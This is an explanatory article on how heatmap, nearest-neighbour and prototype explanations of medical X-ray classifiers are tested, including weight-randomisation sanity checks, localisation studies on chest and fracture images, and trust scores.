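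That figure covers every possible combination of changes to the ten pixels. A hospital usually needs to know only what happens if the whole tag is removed, which takes one additional run per X-ray. It can repeat the comparison on a few hundred patients to see how often the diagnosis changes. Researchers can also plant a tag in the training images, so that they know in advance which shortcut the model could have learned.

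It is hard to decide what should replace the tag. A black rectangle may lower the score only because the network has never seen one, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised against tests of this kind. Copying in nearby background looks more natural, and trying several replacements shows whether the result depends on the choice. For a fracture line, the replacement has to look like intact bone. One approach is to have a second network gradually alter the image until the classifier's score falls, as in the experiment described in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*. These changes look more like anatomy than a black rectangle does, but the second network may alter several features at once, in which case the drop in score can't be attributed to any one of them.

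## Testing heatmaps with random weights, repeated training and marked lesions

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a trained fracture classifier looks like, so researchers check heatmaps indirectly. They can replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. They can retrain the network, or alter the X-ray slightly, and see whether the heatmap stays much the same. They can also compare the heatmap with a lesion that experts have outlined.

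A useless heatmap can pass some of these tests. A program that always coloured the end of the radius, where many wrist fractures occur, would produce the same heatmap after every retraining and would often mark the fracture. It would fail only the random-weights test, because its heatmap would not change when the network's weights were randomised. A program that coloured pixels at random would pass that test but fail the other two.

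### Randomising the weights

A network stores everything it has learned in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap (or saliency map) can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after the weights are gone. Their test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
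3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

They compared the heatmaps using several measures. Rank correlation ranks the pixels in each heatmap by credit and compares the two rankings. It equals 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

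Most of the published heatmaps come from Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as random values replaced the trained weights. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass and produces crisp outlines, hardly changed at any stage.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original heatmaps and those from the randomised network stayed high when they ignored the plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

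In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. These networks could only guess on unseen images. Their IG heatmaps of handwritten digits had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but the digit was still clearly visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the heatmaps for legitimate explanations.

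### Why the bone stays visible in an IG heatmap

This happens because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline image. With a black baseline, this difference is the pixel's brightness, which doesn't depend on the network. The hypothetical wrist image below has four pixels, and the random network's gradients are unrelated to the trained network's.

| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Credit, trained | Average gradient, random | Credit, random |
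|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| Soft tissue | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Inner bone | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Outer bone | 0.90 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.6 | −0.54 |

Software often drops the signs of the attributions, and both heatmaps then show bright bone on a dark background. Their rank correlation is 0.8 without the signs and 0.2 with them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of gradients, and found that the image's structure dominated the product.

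The choice of baseline image affects which features still show in the heatmap when the weights are random. In the earlier example of a dark crack (0.3) between two bright pixels of bone (0.8), a blurred baseline of about 0.63 differs from the crack by 0.33 and from the bone by 0.17. With random gradients of similar size, the crack would therefore get about twice as much colour as the bone. If the baseline is instead an estimate of the intact bone, it differs from the X-ray only at the crack, so the crack receives all the credit whatever the weights are.

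With the baselines that suit fracture lines best, a heatmap can mark the break precisely even if the network has learned nothing. The total credit might reveal the problem, since it must equal the difference between the network's scores for the image and the baseline, and a random network may score both almost alike. But display software usually rescales each heatmap so that its strongest pixel gets the full colour, which hides the total.

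### Objections to the randomisation test

A convolutional network's filters still respond to edges when its weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network of one random three-by-three filter, whose heatmaps looked like the output of an edge detector. Heatmaps from before and after randomisation therefore look somewhat alike because of the network's design, even if the method reflects the network faithfully.

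*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the random-weights test also depends on the data and the task. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network should rely on the bird, and a random network responds to the same outline because the picture contains little else. The study put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps looked different from those for a random network, so it passed the modified test. The plain gradient also passed.

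Wrist X-rays resemble the single-bird photographs because the bones are their most prominent feature. A heatmap that still shows the skeleton after the model's weights are randomised is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appears.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome may depend on how the random weights are drawn. For IG on an Inception network, it found a rank correlation close to zero once the last layer was randomised, which agrees with the signed comparison of 2018. Whether IG passes therefore depends largely on the measure and on how the software displays the result. The version of the test that IG fails is the relevant one for clinicians, because they see a picture and not a correlation coefficient.

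Despite these objections, a method that truly ignores the network's weights still fails as an explanation of its predictions. The objections do mean that passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change when the network changes and still attribute the prediction to the wrong pixels.

### Altering the image or retraining the network

Two 2017 papers, which Adebayo and colleagues cite as attacks on heatmaps, examine whether heatmaps are stable. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues add the same constant to every pixel and adjust the network to cancel it, so its outputs stay the same. Suppose a network's score is half the brightness of one pixel, the pixel's brightness is 0.8, and the baseline image is all zeros. IG gives the pixel a credit of 0.40. If another version of the software subtracts 0.5 from every brightness and the network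 adds it back, the pixel is stored as 0.3. The score is still 0.40, but with the baseline still at zero, IG now gives the pixel a credit of 0.15.

One defence of IG is that the all-zero baseline image is black in the first version and mid-grey in the second, so the input is compared with a different image in each. Using a black baseline in both versions gives 0.40 each time.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, found changes to images that are too small to notice but substantially alter the heatmap without changing the predicted class. Because they deliberately searched for the most disruptive changes, their result doesn't show how often ordinary scanner noise has the same effect.

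Retraining is a more realistic disturbance, since suppliers update their products. Testers train the same network design twice from different random starting points, check that both networks predict about equally well, and compare their heatmaps for the same X-ray. A large difference is hard to interpret because the heatmap method may be unstable, or the networks may rely on different features, as in the example of the hospital with two machines.

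### Eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays

The most thorough application of these tests to medical images is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a preprint that led to a journal article in 2021. The team used two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images with pneumothorax marked pixel by pixel and one of 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. On each they trained two common network designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936. They then ran eight methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and IG with 25 steps.

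The localisation test treated the heatmap as a classifier of pixels. If a lesion covers 200 of 10,000 pixels and 100 of the heatmap's 400 strongest pixels lie inside it, precision is 25% and recall is 50%. Precision changes with the number of pixels selected, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages it over all levels of recall. In this example, a random heatmap would have an AUPRC of about 0.02, because the lesion covers 2% of the image.

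Arun and colleagues compared each method with a network trained to locate the lesion and with the average of all the marked lesions in the training and validation images, which is the same picture for every patient. For pneumothorax, the average had an AUPRC of 0.142, significantly better than IG, and the locating network scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the average scored 0.465, better than every method except XRAI, which collects IG credit into regions and scored 0.519. The locating network scored 0.596.

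The randomisation test had a sensible threshold. To pass, a heatmap made after all the weights were randomised had to resemble the original less than two different patients' heatmaps resemble each other. The table gives IG's results. "Pixel AUC" is the probability that a pixel inside the lesion gets more credit than one outside it.

| Measure | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUC of IG | 0.669 | 0.787 |
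| Pixel AUC of the average lesion | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Pixel AUC of the locating network | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| SSIM of IG heatmaps before and after randomisation | 0.306 | 0.230 |
| Threshold, which the SSIM should fall below | 0.239 | 0.212 |

IG failed the randomisation test on both collections, though narrowly on pneumonia. Other results were also close. For example, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed most clearly in 2018, passed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.355, just below the threshold of 0.359. The scores are therefore more informative than the pass and fail labels.

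A result on pneumonia is more damaging to IG. Arun and colleagues found no significant difference in localisation between IG heatmaps from the trained network (AUC 0.936) and those from a random network (AUC 0.5). The multiplication described above may explain this. Pneumonia appears as a pale patch in a dark lung, so with a black baseline image it would receive credit under any weights. Pneumothorax is dark, and the trained network's IG heatmaps did localise it better than the random network's. But this explanation remains a guess, because the study's description of IG doesn't give the baseline's colour.

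XRAI located lesions best on both collections but failed the randomisation test on both, with an SSIM of 0.814 against a threshold of 0.631 for pneumothorax. How well a method locates lesions can therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity to the weights.

To test stability, Arun and colleagues trained a second Inception network and compared the two sets of heatmaps. IG's SSIM was below their minimum of 0.5 on both collections, and it fell further when they compared Inception with DenseNet. XRAI scored highest (0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia) and SmoothGrad lowest (0.176 and 0.270).

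These stability scores deserve less weight than the localisation scores. The minimum of 0.5 is just the middle of the scale. SSIM also gives higher scores to smooth heatmaps than to speckled ones, so XRAI's broad regions have an advantage over IG's single pixels. The networks trained to locate pneumothorax reached 0.976, but their outputs are probably close to zero over most of each image, so any two would look alike almost everywhere.

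They advised using a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to locate an abnormality. Commercial fracture products that draw boxes already do this.

### Radiologists' outlines and the average lesion

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues widened the comparison from two conditions to ten, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They tested seven heatmap methods against human experts on chest X-rays. The heatmaps consistently did worse than radiologists, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, concluded that they weren't reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. *XBench*, a 2025 benchmark, describes the gap as large and reports that heatmaps do especially badly on small or fine-grained abnormalities. They may therefore also do badly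 on hairline fractures, although the study didn't test any bones of the arm or leg.

The human comparison is useful because radiologists don't draw identical outlines either. A heatmap that overlaps imperfectly with one expert's outline might still match it as well as a colleague's drawing does. Saporta and colleagues' finding rules out this possibility for the methods they tested.

A later test on outlines from the same benchmark gave slightly more encouraging results. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that heatmaps from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays matched the true outlines clearly better than shuffled ones, so ordinary classifiers' heatmaps do carry some information about the individual patient. The study mainly tested vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about an image. None of the methods it tried on those models placed more than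 22% of its total credit inside the radiologists' outline. One method put its strongest pixel inside the outline in 44% to 51% of cases while placing at most 20% of its credit there, so the same heatmaps can look fair or poor depending on the measure.

In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad again compared heatmaps with average lesions. They audited four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) on three public chest X-ray datasets and an extra group of patients with pneumothorax. On typical cases, the models' attention heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical averages, according to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation tied to the individual image only on atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly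 from the average picture.

A hypothetical example shows why the atypical cases matter so much. Suppose 100 wrists are broken, 80 in the usual place and 20 elsewhere. A fixed patch over the usual place hits 80 fractures. A classifier's heatmap might hit 70 of the usual fractures and 15 of the unusual ones, for a total of 85. The totals are close, but the patch hits none of the unusual fractures. Another heatmap could also total 85 by hitting all 80 usual fractures and only 5 unusual ones, and it would deserve much less confidence than the first.

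The audit also included a reader study with two radiologists and 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with radiologists' markings, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps higher, The New Indian Express reports. The researchers suggested that a broader heatmap may be more useful to a doctor who wants to see a lesion's surroundings and judge its extent. Two raters are too few to establish which model's heatmaps are more useful, but their ratings are a reason not to treat overlap as a measure of usefulness.

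These findings apply only partly to fracture classifiers. The heatmaps came from the models' attention, the internal weights by which such a model combines parts of its input, not from IG. The text can also influence the result, as localisation got worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. The study's principal investigator, Syed Faizan, said the models may diagnose first and use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. A fracture classifier receives no text, but it can still learn where fractures usually occur, so the comparison with an average is just as necessary.

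### Fractures marked by specialists

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) ran a localisation test on bone X-rays that included IG. They took six networks already trained on photographs and retrained only the final layer to separate fractured from healthy X-rays. Five had undergone adversarial training or a similar procedure, which makes a network resist tiny changes designed to fool it. The sixth, an ordinary ResNet, classified 93.5% of the unaltered test images correctly but none after such changes, whereas the most resistant network, MeanSparse, kept 87% accuracy.

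Specialists marked the important points on 69 fracture X-rays. For each heatmap, Najafi and colleagues kept the strongest 5%, 15% or 25% of pixels and calculated the share of marked points that fell among them. The same number of pixels chosen at random would contain about 5%, 15% or 25% of the points.

| Network and method | Strongest 5% of pixels | Strongest 15% | Strongest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
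| Random pixels (expected) | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Ordinary network, IG | 3.6% | 10.6% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary network, plain gradient | 10.4% | 25.8% | 37.9% |
| MeanSparse, IG | 29.1% | 57.4% | 69.6% |
| MeanSparse, plain gradient | 31.7% | 62.7% | 76.0% |

For the ordinary network, IG did slightly worse than random pixels, while the plain gradient did about twice as well as chance at the strictest cut-off on the same X-rays. So the network did respond to the fracture area to some degree, and part of IG's failure must come from the method. The plain gradient also had higher coverage than IG for all the other networks. The cause may again be that IG multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, which gives little credit to pixels close to the baseline in value. Najafi and colleagues used either an all-zero or a mean-shifted baseline image.

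Najafi and colleagues concluded that resistant networks attend to more clinically meaningful areas. The difference between MeanSparse and the ordinary network is large enough to take seriously. But the six networks also differ in design (some are transformers), so resistance to attack isn't the only possible cause. Coverage also doesn't follow the order of resistance exactly. The fourth most resistant network had better IG coverage than the third at every cut-off, and better than the second at the strictest one.

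The study also describes its specialists inconsistently, as a radiologist in some places and two orthopaedic surgeons in others. The test set held 506 images, about half of them showing fractures, but only 69 unique fracture images remained after the researchers removed rotated and duplicate copies. The accuracy figures may therefore count many fractures several times, and any copies in the training set would inflate them further.

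An earlier fracture study by Lysdahlgaard used Grad-CAM with 20 networks on wrist and elbow X-rays. Shah, Wajid and colleagues summarise its results as Dice scores in *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning* (2026). A Dice score is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. Scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 for wrist fractures, depending on the network and its training settings, and from 0.18 to 0.84 for elbow fractures. No score for metal implants exceeded 0.15.

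Dice penalises a coarse heatmap severely when the target is small. If a specialist marks a crack of 100 pixels and the heatmap covers it completely with a patch of 1,000, the score is 200/1,100, or 0.18. A low score can therefore mean that the Grad-CAM heatmap covered the crack but was too large. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly describes heatmaps for small lung nodules that covered much of the lung.

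### Reading a hit or a miss

The 20 elbow networks classified only 60% of test images correctly on average, and the best classified 73% correctly, yet heatmap overlap with marked fractures reached 0.84. A well-placed heatmap evidently doesn't require an accurate classifier, so its location doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

A heatmap that overlaps the marked fracture does not establish that the network relies on the fracture. The colour may come from the baseline image, the brightness of the bone or a learned bias towards places where fractures usually occur. In an extreme case, *Attention Without Grounding* reports that the answers of LLaVA-RAD, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, agreed 99.1% of the time with those it gave from the text alone. Even a heatmap exactly on the lesion would reveal almost nothing about the source of such answers.

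A heatmap that misses the fracture is just as ambiguous. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, lies largely outside the marked lesion. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful heatmap highlights the tube and gets a poor localisation score, even though it reveals a shortcut that a hospital would want to know about. Saturation or an unsuitable baseline image can produce an equally poor score for a network that uses the lesion properly. To tell these cases apart, someone has to change the tube or the lesion in the image and run the network again.

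The same ambiguity arose in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma in photographs of the retina. For glaucoma cases in the researchers' own dataset, most heatmaps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. On images from other sources, the heatmaps no longer matched those criteria and the networks became less accurate. The researchers suspected that poor generalisation caused both changes, but said flaws in the heatmap methods were also a possible cause. A hospital could in principle watch for such a shift in its own heatmaps. If it has confirmed diagnoses, though, it can measure the classifier's accuracy on its patients directly, without relying on the heatmaps being faithful.

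## Nearest-neighbour explanations: how similar X-rays are found and what the similarity means

A nearest-neighbour explanation depends on how the software measures the distance between embeddings, and two X-rays can have close embeddings for reasons unrelated to the bone. It needs no baseline image because it doesn't divide the score among pixels.

### The search

The software finds the neighbours in five steps:

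1. It runs every X-ray in a library through the trained classifier and stores each embedding with the image's label. It has to repeat this whenever the supplier retrains the network.
2. It runs the new X-ray through the same network.
3. It measures how far the new embedding is from each stored one.
4. It sorts the library by that distance.
5. It displays the first k images with their labels. A screen for doctors might show four or five.

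Most systems use one of two measures in the third step. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many numbers as the embedding has. For a query q and a stored image s:

distance = √((q₁ − s₁)² + (q₂ − s₂)² + … + (qₙ − sₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two embeddings:

cosine = (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ) / (length of q × length of s)

The length of an embedding is its distance from zero. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

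Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank stored images differently. For example, a query might have the embedding (1, 3) and two stored images the embeddings (3, 9) and (2, 2). The first stored embedding is three times the query's, so its cosine similarity to the query is 1, but its distance is 6.3. The second has a cosine similarity of 0.89 and a distance of 1.4. The first image is therefore the closer match by cosine similarity, and the second by Euclidean distance. If the software scales all embeddings to the same length beforehand, both measures give the same ranking.

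### A neighbour chosen by the scanner

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, each measured relative to the library's average. The first is a fracture signal, positive for broken wrists and negative for intact ones. The second is a scanner signal, positive for one machine and negative for another. The patient has a broken wrist, and her X-ray's embedding is (1, 3).

| Stored X-ray | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
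|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, other scanner | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 6 |
| Normal wrist, same scanner | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | 2 |

Both measures rank the normal wrist as closest because the scanner signal varies more than the fracture signal and so affects the comparison more. The doctor therefore sees an intact wrist presented as the best match for a broken one.

It would be natural to conclude that the classifier relies on the scanner, but the neighbour doesn't show that. The classifier's final step multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, whereas the search counts every number equally. Two classifiers with these same embeddings and a constant of zero could have very different final weights:

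| Final weights | Logit of the query | Logit of the fracture, other scanner | Logit of the normal wrist, same scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), fracture signal only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1), scanner signal only | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The first classifier labels all three X-rays correctly without using information about the scanner, while the second uses only that information. Both retrieve the same neighbour, so a doctor can't tell from the display which classifier her hospital has bought.

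Multiplying each number by its final weight before the search would distinguish the two classifiers. The first classifier's embeddings become (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the fracture is now nearest. The second's become (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 3), so the normal wrist stays nearest. The neighbours then reflect the score more closely, but they may look less similar to a doctor because the search ignores anything the score doesn't use.

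### Which similarity measures pass basic tests

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 similarity measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They used three tests, which they regard as minimum requirements.

A similarity measure fails Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test if it ranks the X-ray library in much the same order for a trained network as for one with random weights. The identical class test checks whether the nearest training example belongs to the class the model predicted.

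For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained a model to distinguish only those groups. They then checked whether the nearest example came from the same original class as the test item. A fracture classifier is similar, since its training label "fracture" covers many kinds of break.

| Similarity measure | Random-weights test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
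|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean, embedding | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, embedding | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product, embedding | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last two columns give average success rates, which varied widely between datasets. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out that a random choice would succeed at a rate of 1 divided by the number of classes. That is 50% for a model whose only classes are "fracture" and "normal".

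Embeddings did much better than raw inputs at matching the predicted class, but no better at matching the subclass. If this carries over to X-rays, a search by embedding will usually return a fracture when the model predicts one, but it will often be the wrong kind for a doctor who wants a comparable case.

The dot product is the numerator of the cosine formula. Because it is not divided by the vectors' lengths, it can rank an unrelated image above an identical one. For a query at (1, 1), an identical stored image has a dot product of 2. An unrelated image at (5, −1) has a dot product of 4 and ranks higher, although its cosine is only 0.55. A few stored images with very large feature values can therefore be retrieved for many different patients.

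Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which compares how two examples would change the network's weights in training. Calculating the gradient requires a label, and for a new X-ray the method uses the predicted one. This helps the method pass the class test, but it's a drawback for a clinician who wants to know whether the prediction is right.

If the gradients in a two-class model come only from its final step, the similarity is the cosine of the two embeddings, multiplied by +1 if the stored label matches the prediction and by −1 if it doesn't. Embeddings averaged from ReLU outputs contain no negative numbers, so their cosines are never negative. When the model predicts a fracture, every stored fracture therefore ranks at least as high as every stored normal wrist, even if the prediction is wrong.

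### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

With an ordinary search, the neighbours' labels can disagree with the prediction, and developers have tried to use this as a warning. The simplest measure is the share of neighbours that have the predicted label. However, training arranges the embeddings so that the model's final step can separate the classes, so a misclassified X-ray may well have neighbours from the wrong class.

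Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, therefore searched at every layer of the network instead of only the last. To keep this fast, they used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar lists of numbers into the same bucket, so that the software measures distances only within a bucket. Their method then counts the neighbours that contradict each possible label. For an image x and a candidate label j, the nonconformity is:

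α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

Suppose a network has three layers and the software takes five neighbours at each. Three of the neighbours are fractures at the first layer, four at the second and five at the third. The nonconformity of "fracture" is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and that of "normal" is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.

To judge whether 3 is a lot, the method uses a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training:

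p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity, for their true label, is at least α(x, j)

If 40 of 100 calibration images have a nonconformity of 3 or more, p is 0.40 for "fracture". If one has 12 or more, p is 0.01 for "normal". The method predicts the label with the larger p. That p is the credibility, here 0.40. The confidence is 1 minus the smaller p, here 0.99.

Confidence can be high even for an X-ray that resembles nothing in the library. If the neighbours split 8 to 7, many of them contradict each label, so both p values may be tiny, say 0.05 and 0.04. The confidence is then 0.96, but the credibility is only 0.05. Papernot and McDaniel therefore focused on credibility.

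The method was tested on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with 75 neighbours per layer. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. When the handwriting network received letters instead of digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's own average probability for its chosen digit was 33%. When the house-number network received pictures of animals and objects, the figures were 15% and 52%.

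These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because credibility and the network's own probability are on different scales. On ordinary house numbers, credibility ranged widely, while the network's probability was mostly above 0.8. A credibility cut-off that catches unfamiliar images could therefore also flag many familiar ones. Letters also differ from digits much more than one hospital's wrist X-rays differ from another's, so X-rays from a new hospital may be harder to detect as unfamiliar.

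### The trust score and later tests

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a measure that compares two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

Before measuring distances, the software can discard the most isolated examples of each class, since these may be outliers or mistakes. A score above 1 means the X-ray is closer to the predicted class than to any other.

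In the scanner example, if the library held only those two images and the model correctly predicted a fracture, the trust score would be 2/6 = 0.33, which would be a warning about a correct prediction. Adding a fracture from the same scanner, at (1, 2), would reduce the distance to the predicted class to 1 and raise the trust score to 2. The warning therefore depends on which scanners the library covers as well as on the model.

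On five small datasets with few variables, Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the models' own confidence. The score gave little or no improvement with networks that classify images, and they describe the result on a collection of photographs in 100 classes as essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

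They also proved, under certain assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a high enough score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier for the available data. But even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If a hip fracture doesn't show on an X-ray, the best possible reading of the image may be "normal", and a high trust score would support that reading.

More recent results are no more encouraging. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on small photographs and measured how well different signals separated its errors from its correct predictions. The network's highest probability had an AUC of 0.923, while the distance to the average embedding of the predicted class had an AUC of 0.822. Two confidence measures combined had an AUC of 0.924, which fell to 0.881 when the distance was added. The result comes from a single training run on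 a non-medical dataset, but it agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found on images.

*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) tested whether an image's distance from its nearest training images can reveal that it comes from a different source. The test used 13 networks that classify skin lesions and two public image collections, one of which supplied the labelled training images. If distance were useful for this, images from the other collection would be farther from the training images than new images from the same collection. With ten neighbours, they tended to be closer, and the AUC was 0.414, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

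The embeddings still contained information about the source. Tran trained separate small classifiers to recognise the source from the same embeddings, and they reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81. A trained classifier can pick out the relevant numbers in an embedding, whereas the distance measure combines all of them.

These networks were trained to make the two collections indistinguishable, so an ordinary fracture classifier might behave differently. But hospitals may well want a network trained to ignore differences between scanners, and for such a network a short distance is poor evidence that a patient's X-ray resembles the training data.

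On images, neighbours have not proved consistently better than the classifier's own score for judging whether a prediction is right. A hospital that wants to display label agreement among neighbours as a measure of reliability should first check on its own confirmed cases that it adds information beyond that score.

### Influence functions

Nearest-neighbour search doesn't show which X-rays led the model to its answer, though doctors may assume that the displayed ones did. A library image may not have been in the training set, and a training image that looks almost identical to the patient's may have made no difference because the network learned the same thing from hundreds of others.

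Influence functions address this question directly. As Hanawa and colleagues describe the method, which Koh and Liang proposed in 2017, it estimates how much the error on the new image would grow if one training image had been missing:

influence = loss without the training image − loss with it

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a fracture with a score of 0.83, a common loss is −ln(0.83) = 0.186. If leaving out one training X-ray would lower the score to 0.80, the loss would rise to 0.223, and the influence of that X-ray is the difference, 0.037. Retraining the network once for every training image would take far too long, so the method approximates each image's influence from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

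The influence function did badly on Hanawa and colleagues' class and subclass tests, largely because it kept selecting the same few training examples, which had very large gradients. However, those tests measure whether an example would seem sensible to a user, and an image can affect a model without looking like the patient's X-ray. Developers need estimates of influence to find training images that might have taught a network a mistake, while a doctor comparing a patient with similar past cases needs nearest neighbours.

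### Prototype networks for spinal fractures

A prototype network uses the comparison to make its prediction. *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues, 2024) presents one for images of single vertebrae taken from computed tomography (CT) scans. The network distinguishes healthy vertebrae from those with medium fractures, which have lost 25% to 40% of their height, and those with severe fractures, which have lost more.

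The network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and computes an embedding for each patch. It compares these embeddings with prototypes, which are embeddings learned in training and illustrated by the closest-matching part of a training image. For each prototype, the network takes the highest similarity to any patch, multiplies it by a weight for each grade and adds the result to that grade's score. The weights start at 1 for the prototype's own grade and −0.5 for the others. A match with a severe-fracture prototype therefore raises a vertebra's score for "severe", whereas neighbours that software retrieves after the prediction do not affect the score.

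Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report an average per-class accuracy of 76.3% for their prototype network, compared with 72.5% for a similar network without prototypes. The test set contained only 18 medium and 14 severe fractures. Both networks graded 13 of the medium fractures correctly, and the prototype network graded 9 of the severe ones correctly, compared with 8 for the other network. Most of the remaining gain was on healthy vertebrae. These results show that a network can use prototypes without losing accuracy, but not that prototypes improve the grading of fractures.

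Two radiologists looked at each of these 32 fractures with its three closest prototypes. They answered yes or no to whether each prototype was relevant to explaining the grade, and whether the highlighted parts of the two images looked alike. For each question, a case counted as a yes if at least two of its three prototypes got a yes.

| Question | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
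| Prototypes relevant to the grade | 100% | 84% |
| Highlighted parts look alike | 59% | 65% |

The radiologists considered most of the prototypes relevant, but in more than a third of cases they didn't see the resemblance the network computed. The ratings also don't measure whether prototypes help anyone grade fractures more accurately or notice when the network is wrong.

One prototype for healthy vertebrae was centred on the windpipe. Most chest-level vertebrae in the data had no fracture, so a nearby windpipe predicted "healthy", and the model seems to have learned this shortcut. Prototype matches feed into the model's score, so they are more direct evidence of what it uses than a retrieved neighbour would be. A developer could remove that prototype and test the model again.

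### Computed similarity and doctors' judgement

In *Dissimilar Similarities*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues in Milan tested whether X-rays that a network treats as similar also look similar to doctors. They trained a network to classify spinal X-rays and chose 18 cases of medium to high difficulty. For each case, they retrieved four training images using cosine and Euclidean distance between embeddings. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two radiologists rated the clinical similarity of all 72 retrieved images from 1 (completely different) to 4 (very similar). The doctors were asked to consider the part of the spine, the features of any fracture and anything else that would make the case instructive.

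The rank correlation with the doctors' median rating was 0.41 for cosine similarity and −0.34 for Euclidean distance, which is negative because a larger distance means less similarity. The difference in strength was not statistically significant, so the study gives only weak grounds for preferring cosine. The doctors' ratings correlated with one another at 0.64, and those of the two surgeons at 0.76, so both measures matched the doctors' ratings less closely than the doctors' ratings matched each other.

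The real gap may be smaller than the measured one. The doctors rated only images that the software had already retrieved as similar, and correlations tend to be lower when every item comes from one end of the scale. The network also used images with adjusted brightness and contrast, while the doctors saw the originals. The sample was small, with four raters and 18 starting cases.

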